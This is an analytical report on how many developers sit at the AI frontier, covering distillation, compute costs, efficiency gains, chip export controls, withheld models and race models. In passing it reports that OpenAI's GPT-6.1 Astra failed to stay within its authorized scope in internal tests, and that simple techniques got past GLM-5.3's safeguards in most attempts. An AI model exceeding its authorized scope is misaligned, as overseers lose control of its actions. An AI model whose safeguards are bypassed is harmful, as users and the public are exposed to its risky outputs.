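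A proper test would need OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to block distillers at about the same time and keep them out for longer than it takes to develop a model. The three companies began sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in April 2026. Even if they blocked distillers successfully, the effect would be gradual, because the followers would still have the data they had already collected and open-weight models distilled from American ones. Washington would be largely right if the followers' lag on held-out benchmarks doubled over the following year, and Xu would be largely right if it grew by a month or two and then shrank again.

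Comparing companies would help separate this effect from causes that affect all Chinese developers, such as chip shortages. If distillation matters a great deal, the companies that used it most should slow down more than those that used it least. Nobody outside the companies knows which companies those are. Anthropic's figures cover only distillation of Claude, and by those figures MiniMax did far more of it than DeepSeek, which has had the stronger models.

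The pattern of a follower's skills is less conclusive. Moonshot collected data on programming, tool use and vision from Claude, and its model Kimi K3 is strongest in those areas and much weaker at exploiting software flaws. Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a decision to concentrate on what customers pay for. A developer could test the effect of distillation more cleanly by training the same model twice, with and without a leader's outputs, and publishing both results. Guo and colleagues came close with R1-Zero, but they tested only one model, in early 2025, and its base model's training data already included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models.

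## How high is the compute barrier to the frontier?

Even a follower that distills needs a great deal of compute, and the amount depends on which model it wants to match. Matching today's best model takes far more compute than matching last year's best, because the compute needed for any fixed level of capability falls every year. The compute needed to match today's best limits how many developers can lead, while the compute needed to match last year's best limits how many can follow closely. The second limit is the one that matters if the many-developers premise is read as a claim about quick followers.

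### What a frontier training run uses

The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with each model's ECI score from the May 2026 edition. The last two columns convert the compute into hardware. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. The conversion assumes that each chip runs at 30% of that rate during training and rents for $2 an hour, and that the run lasts 90 days.

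| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s busy for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 9,000 | $39 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 | $61 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 210,000 | $930 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 28,000 | $120 million |
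| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1,800 | $8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2,500 | $11 million |

Epoch labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures "speculative" and the other four "likely". It has no figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5, so nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the leading models of 2026 took to train.

Compute also doesn't reliably predict which of two models is better. By these estimates, Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower. DeepSeek-V3.2 used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and came within a point of its score five months later. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so its compute is a poor measure of what the frontier requires.

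The compute used to train companies' flagship models doesn't closely follow the growth of the largest training runs. GPT-5 probably took less compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5 and still did better on a range of benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By Epoch's figures, it took only three times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out nearly two and a half years earlier.

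### Experiments cost more than the final run

Dozens of companies could afford a $120 million training run like GPT-5's, but the final run accounts for less than half of what a leading developer spends on research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024. The GPT-5 run in the table would have used 7% of them for three months. OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments.

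A developer that wants to lead can't easily skip experiments or run them only at small scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers review past algorithmic advances, run some tests of their own, and report that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

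DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million leaves these costs out. It comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, and when R1 came out a month later, many people took it for the price of matching OpenAI. DeepSeek multiplied 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of buying a cluster, and R1's reinforcement learning, which came later.

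The famous figure for V3 is believable, and the same method gives $8 million for V3.2 in the table. But if DeepSeek's experiments cost much more than its final runs, as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, its full compute bill for V3 was well over twice the famous figure. Epoch says many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

### Who has the compute

Epoch's chip-users data cover the five developers that probably have the most compute. The figures, in H100-equivalents, include all the compute each company uses for research, training and serving customers.

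| Developer | December 2025, median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because chips also became more efficient. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies also use their chips for other things, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

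The three companies that have held the ECI record since 2023 are also the top three in this table. But compute alone isn't enough, since Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and was more than a year behind on the index at the time. Epoch's intervals also overlap so much that the order of the top four is uncertain.

The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai spent far less on compute than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Anthropic spent just over 40% as much, or about $6.5 billion. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth of Anthropic's total, or under $700 million. These figures come mostly from press reports and company statements, and Epoch AI warns against treating any single one as completely reliable.

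Some Chinese developers also have large budgets. Epoch's spending data leave out Alibaba because too little information is available, but CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that its capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the three months to September 2026. That is more than Anthropic's cloud bill for the whole of 2025. The comparison is loose, because Alibaba's figure covers assets that last for years, including data centres for its cloud customers, while Anthropic's covers one year's rent. Still, a company with Alibaba's budget can pay for a frontier-sized training run, and its difficulty is getting the chips.

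### The cost of matching last year's frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls over time. Hardware gets cheaper, and better algorithms achieve more with each operation. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper models performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f rises over time.

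A rising f has two effects. Under the *access effect*, reaching any given performance takes less money each year, so more developers can afford it. Under the *performance effect*, any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance each year. Suppose a rich company is the first to build a model with some new capability. A year or two later a company with a moderate budget can afford to build one too, and eventually an individual can. By then the rich company has built a better model.

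So the number of developers that can build last year's best model can grow without limit while the number at the frontier stays at three. The performance effect is reassuring for the selection argument, because customers who want the best model still have to buy from the leaders. The access effect is worrying where some fixed capability is enough to do great harm. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to build defences before others reach that capability, but they doubt that this works everywhere. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

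The leaders' market advantage also shrinks when better performance no longer brings any gain. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so being the leader in that field gives a developer no commercial advantage. If routine office work or programming reaches such a ceiling, a careless follower could compete with careful leaders however far behind it was in general. In contests such as trading or litigation, by contrast, a small advantage can win most of the reward, so a leader could lose its customers to a rival only weeks ahead.

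In the simple version of the model, everyone's budget stays constant and everyone gets the efficiency gains at once. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and each change helps the leaders. Large companies have raised their spending much faster than others, and they keep many of their best algorithms secret. Publishing a model's weights reduces the leaders' advantage, since others can then use its capabilities without training a model themselves.

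#### How fast the requirement falls

How soon followers match a capability depends on the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for that capability falls each year. Estimates of this gain differ by a factor of twenty.

The lowest well-known figure is 3, from a 2024 paper led by Ho that covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates how much compute each level of ability took over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives that paper's main result as 6, with intervals from 2 to 50 across model families.

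The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that score, then fits a line through them. The median line falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives some score levels more weight than others falls 60-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves every two months. MIRI expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

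The later estimates are higher partly because they include some of the gains from reasoning training, which the 2024 paper excludes. They also measure *catch-up* progress, meaning how fast others can reproduce an existing capability, which is easier than creating a new one.

All of these estimates rest on few data points, because developers rarely publish their compute, and a single comparison can be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the compute, by the estimate Epoch was then using. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. The statistical models avoid such results but assume, for instance, that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill, a critic of the 2024 paper, argued that because of this assumption the true rate could be as much as nine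 times slower than estimated. Epoch's guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

#### Ten times less compute

Let *f* be the yearly gain. A capability that takes a leader C operations today will take C/*f*^t operations in t years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can match it once *f*^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln *f* years.

The third column of the table gives the result for a follower whose compute stays fixed, but followers' compute also grows. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, took about 2.4 times as much compute as R1 had in January 2025, which is close to doubling every year. If the follower's compute doubles yearly, the divisor becomes ln 2*f*, which shortens the wait.

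| Yearly gain | Source | Months to match, fixed compute | Months to match, compute doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 paper | 25 | 15 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 15 | 11 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 | 8 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 | 6 |

The best open-weight models have trailed by four to eight months on most measures. With a tenfold compute shortage, only the 60-fold estimate gives a lag that short if compute stays fixed. If compute grows, the 16-fold estimate barely fits too. The 3-fold and 6-fold estimates give much longer lags than those observed.

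One explanation is that the tenfold figure is wrong for final training runs. It describes total spending, and a follower can put a larger share of its compute into training the model it releases. Distillation could also explain it. If distillation cuts the compute needed threefold, a tenfold shortage becomes a 3.3-fold one, and the wait falls from 15 months to 8 if efficiency improves 6-fold a year. Adding that saving to MIRI's figures would probably count it twice, because a distilled model looks like a very efficient one in such data.

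The formula can also estimate the yearly gain from a pair of models, though a single pair gives an unreliable estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with 6.8 times less training compute, by Epoch's estimates. That implies a gain of about 15-fold a year, almost exactly MIRI's median. But the GPT-5 compute figure is speculative. If it is twice the true value, the gain is less than 6-fold, and if it is half the true value, the gain is 39-fold. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5, which reached a level just below GPT-5's with less compute and in less time, gives 170-fold.

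A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long to reach today's frontier as one with a tenth, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. The wait is 20 months at a 16-fold annual gain and more than four years at a 3-fold gain. If the higher estimates are right, companies and universities that are not now seen as competitors could reach today's frontier within two years.

Those small developers may gain less than the formula allows. When researchers compared the Transformer with the older design it replaced, its advantage was 6-fold for a tiny training run and 26-fold for one 30 times larger. If most improvements work this way, the leaders gain the most from each one, and a developer training at a hundredth of their scale gains much less. But Epoch thinks better training data also explains a good deal of the progress, and a small developer can buy or copy data more easily than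 it can buy chips. The tests behind the scale effect were very small, so it is unclear how much it matters for real models.

### Is the barrier rising?

#### Planned data centres

The cost of staying at the frontier is rising fast. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 bill, and forecasts at least ten gigawatts of data centres in 2027. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. In April alone, Anthropic signed expansions with Amazon and Google and added a third supplier, CoreWeave. It also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year.

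A new company can't match that, but it could still find the chips for a frontier-sized run. In its work on who uses AI compute, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five richest developers probably used less than half of them. A run like Grok 4's would need 210,000 chips, little more than 1% of the total.

Money is the tighter limit. Rental prices rose about 30% in the first part of 2026. Even at the old price of $2 an hour, one run of that size would have used up most of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised in April, leaving almost nothing for experiments, staff or a second attempt. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about a tenth of that amount. A well-funded start-up can therefore pay for an attempt at the frontier, but it can't buy the thousands of failed and half-failed experiments that OpenAI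 uses to decide what to put in a run.

The leaders may also leave a smaller share of the world's AI compute for others to rent. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. After two and a half years they have 40%. But the total has grown about 15-fold, so the compute left for everyone else has still grown about 11-fold. As in the model by Pilz and colleagues, the gap between leaders and followers widens, while more developers can reach any fixed level of capability.

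Growth like this can't last long. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. Once the leaders have absorbed most of the spare capacity, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry does. Increasing it fourfold each year would then require industry spending to more than double every year. Epoch expects the leaders' compute growth to slow within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. If followers kept growing while the leaders slowed, the gap could narrow again.

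#### Export controls

Most of the close followers are Chinese, so American export controls raise the barrier for the developers most likely to cross it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned sales of the best AI chips to China in the early 2020s. In October 2023 it also banned exporting them to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting time on a chip counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then soared, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not buy.

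On 16 November 2026 BIS closed that route, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned under scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres and covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. It also requires a licence for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and reports its purchases every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds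 that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The threshold is low, at about 750 H100s by TechCrunch's calculation, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the assumptions used earlier, training DeepSeek-V3.2 on 750 H100s would take seven months, longer than DeepSeek could have waited. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, thinks the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. A Chinese developer could perhaps still rent small blocks of chips at unconnected sites, which would help with experiments but not with one big training run.

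The rule had effects before anyone applied it to a particular customer. Dell and Supermicro told buyers in four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia shipments had stopped, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, a Turkish report based on the *Financial Times*. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No deal had fallen through by late November. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of his company's next models.

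How much it sets them back depends again on the yearly efficiency gain, *f*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that remote access would supply about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle. A developer that loses 24% of its compute falls behind by ln(1/0.76)/ln *f* years, or three months at a 3-fold gain and a little over one month at 16-fold. The 24% average probably understates the harm, because Chinese developers have used the rented chips for their most demanding training. A developer that lost half its training compute would fall behind by almost eight months at 3-fold and three months at 16-fold.

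Three more months would matter because they would extend a careful leader's lead of about half a year by 50%. Whether followers will lose that much time is uncertain. BIS will consider licences case by case, and the rule is interim and open for comment until January. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are looking into renting compute in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China, though people in the industry call this risky and doubt that the companies could find large enough clusters. China has also built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but the same people say these are far from enough.

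Politics could also change the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released it, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi met that week, and China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump floated the idea in an interview of letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer ones have overtaken them. That would keep Chinese developers a generation or more behind in hardware, but it would also limit how far behind they could fall.

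#### China's own chips

The other way around the controls is for China to make its own chips. It has the engineers and the electricity, but according to Hindustan Times it is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, compensates by joining hundreds of thousands of weaker chips into clusters that it says approach the performance of leading American ones. It plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for 2028 and 2029, but by its own specifications the new ones are behind Nvidia's best. Alibaba also designs chips and in September called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful in China.

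The leading Chinese developers have so far kept using Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training, even though the government has urged them to buy domestic chips. DeepSeek may be the first to switch. People familiar with the matter say it has been training its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If V5 trails the frontier by the usual half a year or so, at least one leading Chinese developer could do without what the November rule took away. If V5 arrives late or scores poorly, the cause will be harder to identify, because DeepSeek would have been both short of compute and learning to use unfamiliar hardware.

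## What changes when the strongest models are withheld?

Developers don't have to release the leading models they train. Published counts of frontier developers and estimates of how far others lag mostly compare models that customers can use, so they describe the public frontier. The internal frontier also includes models that only a developer's own staff or chosen partners can use. It is normally ahead of the public frontier by at least the few weeks developers spend testing a model before launch. In 2026 the leading companies widened this gap by holding some models back for months and selling others without their most dangerous abilities.

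### What the leaders held back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't put it on sale. It published a 244-page model card, which is a developer's account of how it tested a model. This was the first one Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Dataconomy (2026) reports that about 50 organizations got access through Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic later added about 150 more.

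The public got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organizations can use Mythos. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely affect that kind of work. Governments can also restrict a model, as when US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organizations after the government approved.

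OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with some of its abilities restricted. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" cyber level on the company's own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model at that level, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, and Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government.

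Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. The restriction was probably short, since Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage, reports four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report of 28 September, said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after that report.

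Other unreleased models are known mainly by their results. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that he used an unreleased research version of Claude. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some staff want to keep future models internal permanently.

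On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### How the starting date changes a lag

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, shows how much the choice of date matters. It had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, succeeding 12.2% of the time in Anthropic's tests compared with 13.7% for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could explain.

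How long a capability takes to spread depends on whether you count from when a developer first has the model or from when the model is released. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, to make them generally available.

| Start of the lag | Date | GLM-5.3's lag |
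|---|---|---|
| Anthropic first has a Mythos-class model | February 2026 | about 6 months |
| Anthropic gives selected partners access | April 2026 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic releases a Mythos-class model to the public | June 2026 | about 2 months |

Counting from February instead of June lengthens the lag from two months to six. Even the two-month figure overstates the lead visible in public models, because Fable 5 has safeguards against this kind of work. A tester who compared GLM-5.3 with only the generally available Claude models might have found the Chinese model ahead at writing exploits.

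The six-month figure is probably too high, though. Z.ai also had its model for some time before releasing it. If the leader holds a model for *h* months before release and the follower holds its own for *k* months, then

internal lag = public lag + *h* − *k*.

GLM-5.3's internal lag in months is 2 + 4 − *k*, where 2 is the public lag, 4 is how long Anthropic held its model, and *k* is how long Z.ai held GLM-5.3. If Z.ai spent a month on final testing, the internal lag was five months. If it held the model as long as Anthropic did, the internal lag was two months, the same as the public lag. Amodei's dates are Anthropic's own, and the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

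Other companies' releases also limit the effect of withholding a model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the last week of April, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview on the held-out PortBench test. Customers could therefore buy a model close to Mythos Preview in general ability two to three months after Anthropic first had that ability, while Anthropic was still withholding its own model.

Correcting for withheld models makes less difference to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was 4.4 months behind the public frontier on the ECI. Mythos Preview probably scored higher than Kimi K3, based on scaling01's estimate. If Anthropic's February model was that good, Kimi K3's lag was between 4.6 and 5.5 months. Withholding therefore hid at most about a month of the lag.

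### What followers lose, and what they don't

Followers can't distil a model they can't query. MiniMax could switch to a new Claude model within a day of its release, but it couldn't have done that with Mythos Preview unless one of the selected partners had given it access. Anyone who wanted to learn from a Mythos-class model had to wait until June instead of starting in February or April, and the version available then limits the riskiest answers.

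Withholding the strongest models probably delays a follower's own model by less than those four months, because followers can still learn from older models and do most of the reinforcement learning themselves.

GLM-5.3's progress on cyber suggests that one developer's restrictions weren't enough to stop cyber capabilities from spreading. GLM-5.2, from June, never succeeded on Anthropic's private set of harder exploitation tasks. Two months later, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4% of them, according to Kumari. Anthropic's safeguards should have kept Z.ai from getting much help with such tasks from Claude in that time, though Z.ai could have learned from OpenAI's models.

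Withholding the strongest models gave defenders a head start of about four months, from April, when partners in Project Glasswing first got access, to the release of GLM-5.3. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same Anthropic researchers found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but anyone can download the model and repeat the tests.

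A developer that withholds a model also gives its rivals a selling point. In mid-April, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and opened it to thousands of developers, as Neowin reported. Amodei says competitors sometimes win customers from Anthropic by advertising looser restrictions on biology. In his full reply, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he estimates that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back.

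This is step 4 of the selection argument, and it gives a developer a reason to release a model once a rival sells one nearly as good. Anthropic's June release came about six weeks after GPT-5.5. Amodei attributes the timing to the new safeguards, and it's hard to tell from outside whether competition also played a part. Anthropic was under more pressure by late November, because it had been a listed company since November 19, with a valuation of around $1.3 trillion, and Google was still releasing Gemini 4 models. Google claims that the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

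### Can withheld models widen the lead?

A developer can keep using a withheld model for its own research. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best internal model widens its lead over everyone who has to use weaker ones. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people. Amodei says AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon.

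Anthropic publishes the most detailed measures of how much its models contribute to AI development. It says Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its systems. It also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI has said less about how much its models contribute, but other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but he gave no measure.

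If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no researcher time, and everything else went at the old speed, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead half the work to double the pace. The real speedup could be smaller, because many experiments have to wait for chips, or larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

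Let *s* be the leader's speed divided by the follower's. The leader's lead grows by *s* − 1 months every month. If *s* is 1.35, four months of exclusive access to a better model would add about 1.4 months to the lead, and if *s* is 2, it would add four. Followers use AI too, including the leaders' older public models, so *s* is smaller than the leader's total speedup from AI.

Nobody has yet shown a sustained doubling of the pace, which would mean the top ECI score rising by about 28 points a year instead of the usual 14 or so. The score rose by 16 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it rose by about 19 a year.

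Measured from Claude Fable 5 in June, the score rises by almost 28 points a year. That would be a doubling of the pace, but the measurement covers only five months, and about eight of the 11.5 points gained came from a single release. The score also rose by almost ten points in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and the pace then slowed.

Amodei disagrees about the trend. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically" faster since about the summer. He can see models that Epoch can't, and Fable 5.2 fits his view. If the next two or three records come as quickly, he was probably right. Even then, AI-assisted research would be only one possible cause, because the leaders' compute is growing quickly too.

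For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls for a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes this as an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. If a new model made research 1.35 times as fast as the one before, a developer would lose about five days of progress from a 14-day wait and about a month from a 90-day wait. Losing a month is enough to affect a lead of a few months, so a developer would have good reason to want its rivals under the same rule.

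### How much outsiders can know

The mathematical proofs are the easiest evidence to check. Anyone with the training can look for errors, and a computer can verify proofs written in Lean, a formal proof language. But a model that is far better at mathematics may be only slightly better at other things, so the manuscripts don't show how far ahead the internal models are in general.

The companies' accounts of their own delays are harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for training its next model, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. The essay concedes that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Mills' sources are numerous but anonymous, and some think the companies should stop training new models, which may colour their accounts.

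Outsiders are getting slightly better information. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's pre-training progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. If regulators received those assessments, they could tell, without waiting for a release, when the internal frontier had advanced.

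Almost all of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai also have unreleased models, so comparing OpenAI's internal model with Google's public one would be a mistake. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in describing a close race, but he knows more about the internal models than most people who estimate these gaps.

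Fewer developers are probably at the internal frontier than at the public one. Insiders credit only OpenAI and Anthropic with much stronger unreleased models, though Google may well have one too. For models released up to the summer of 2026, one to three months seems a reasonable guess for how much withholding adds to followers' lag, after allowing for the time followers hold their own models. The added lag could be much longer for the winter. While Anthropic's general releases are on hold, its internal models can improve for months before the change shows up in any public index.

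## How few developers would be few enough?

Only two or three developers lead the frontier in late 2026, even counting the models they keep to themselves. The selection argument assumes many developers, but nobody has specified how many, and two companies can race as hard as ten. In most of the models that economists and AI researchers have built of such races, the risk rises with the number of competitors, but it also depends heavily on how far apart they are and how much they can see of one another.

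### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. The other teams' precautions don't change that chance, because those teams never finish building their AI.

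Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice, they all pick the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team wins one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Setting the gain, ε*se*/μ, equal to the loss, ε/*n*, gives

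*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

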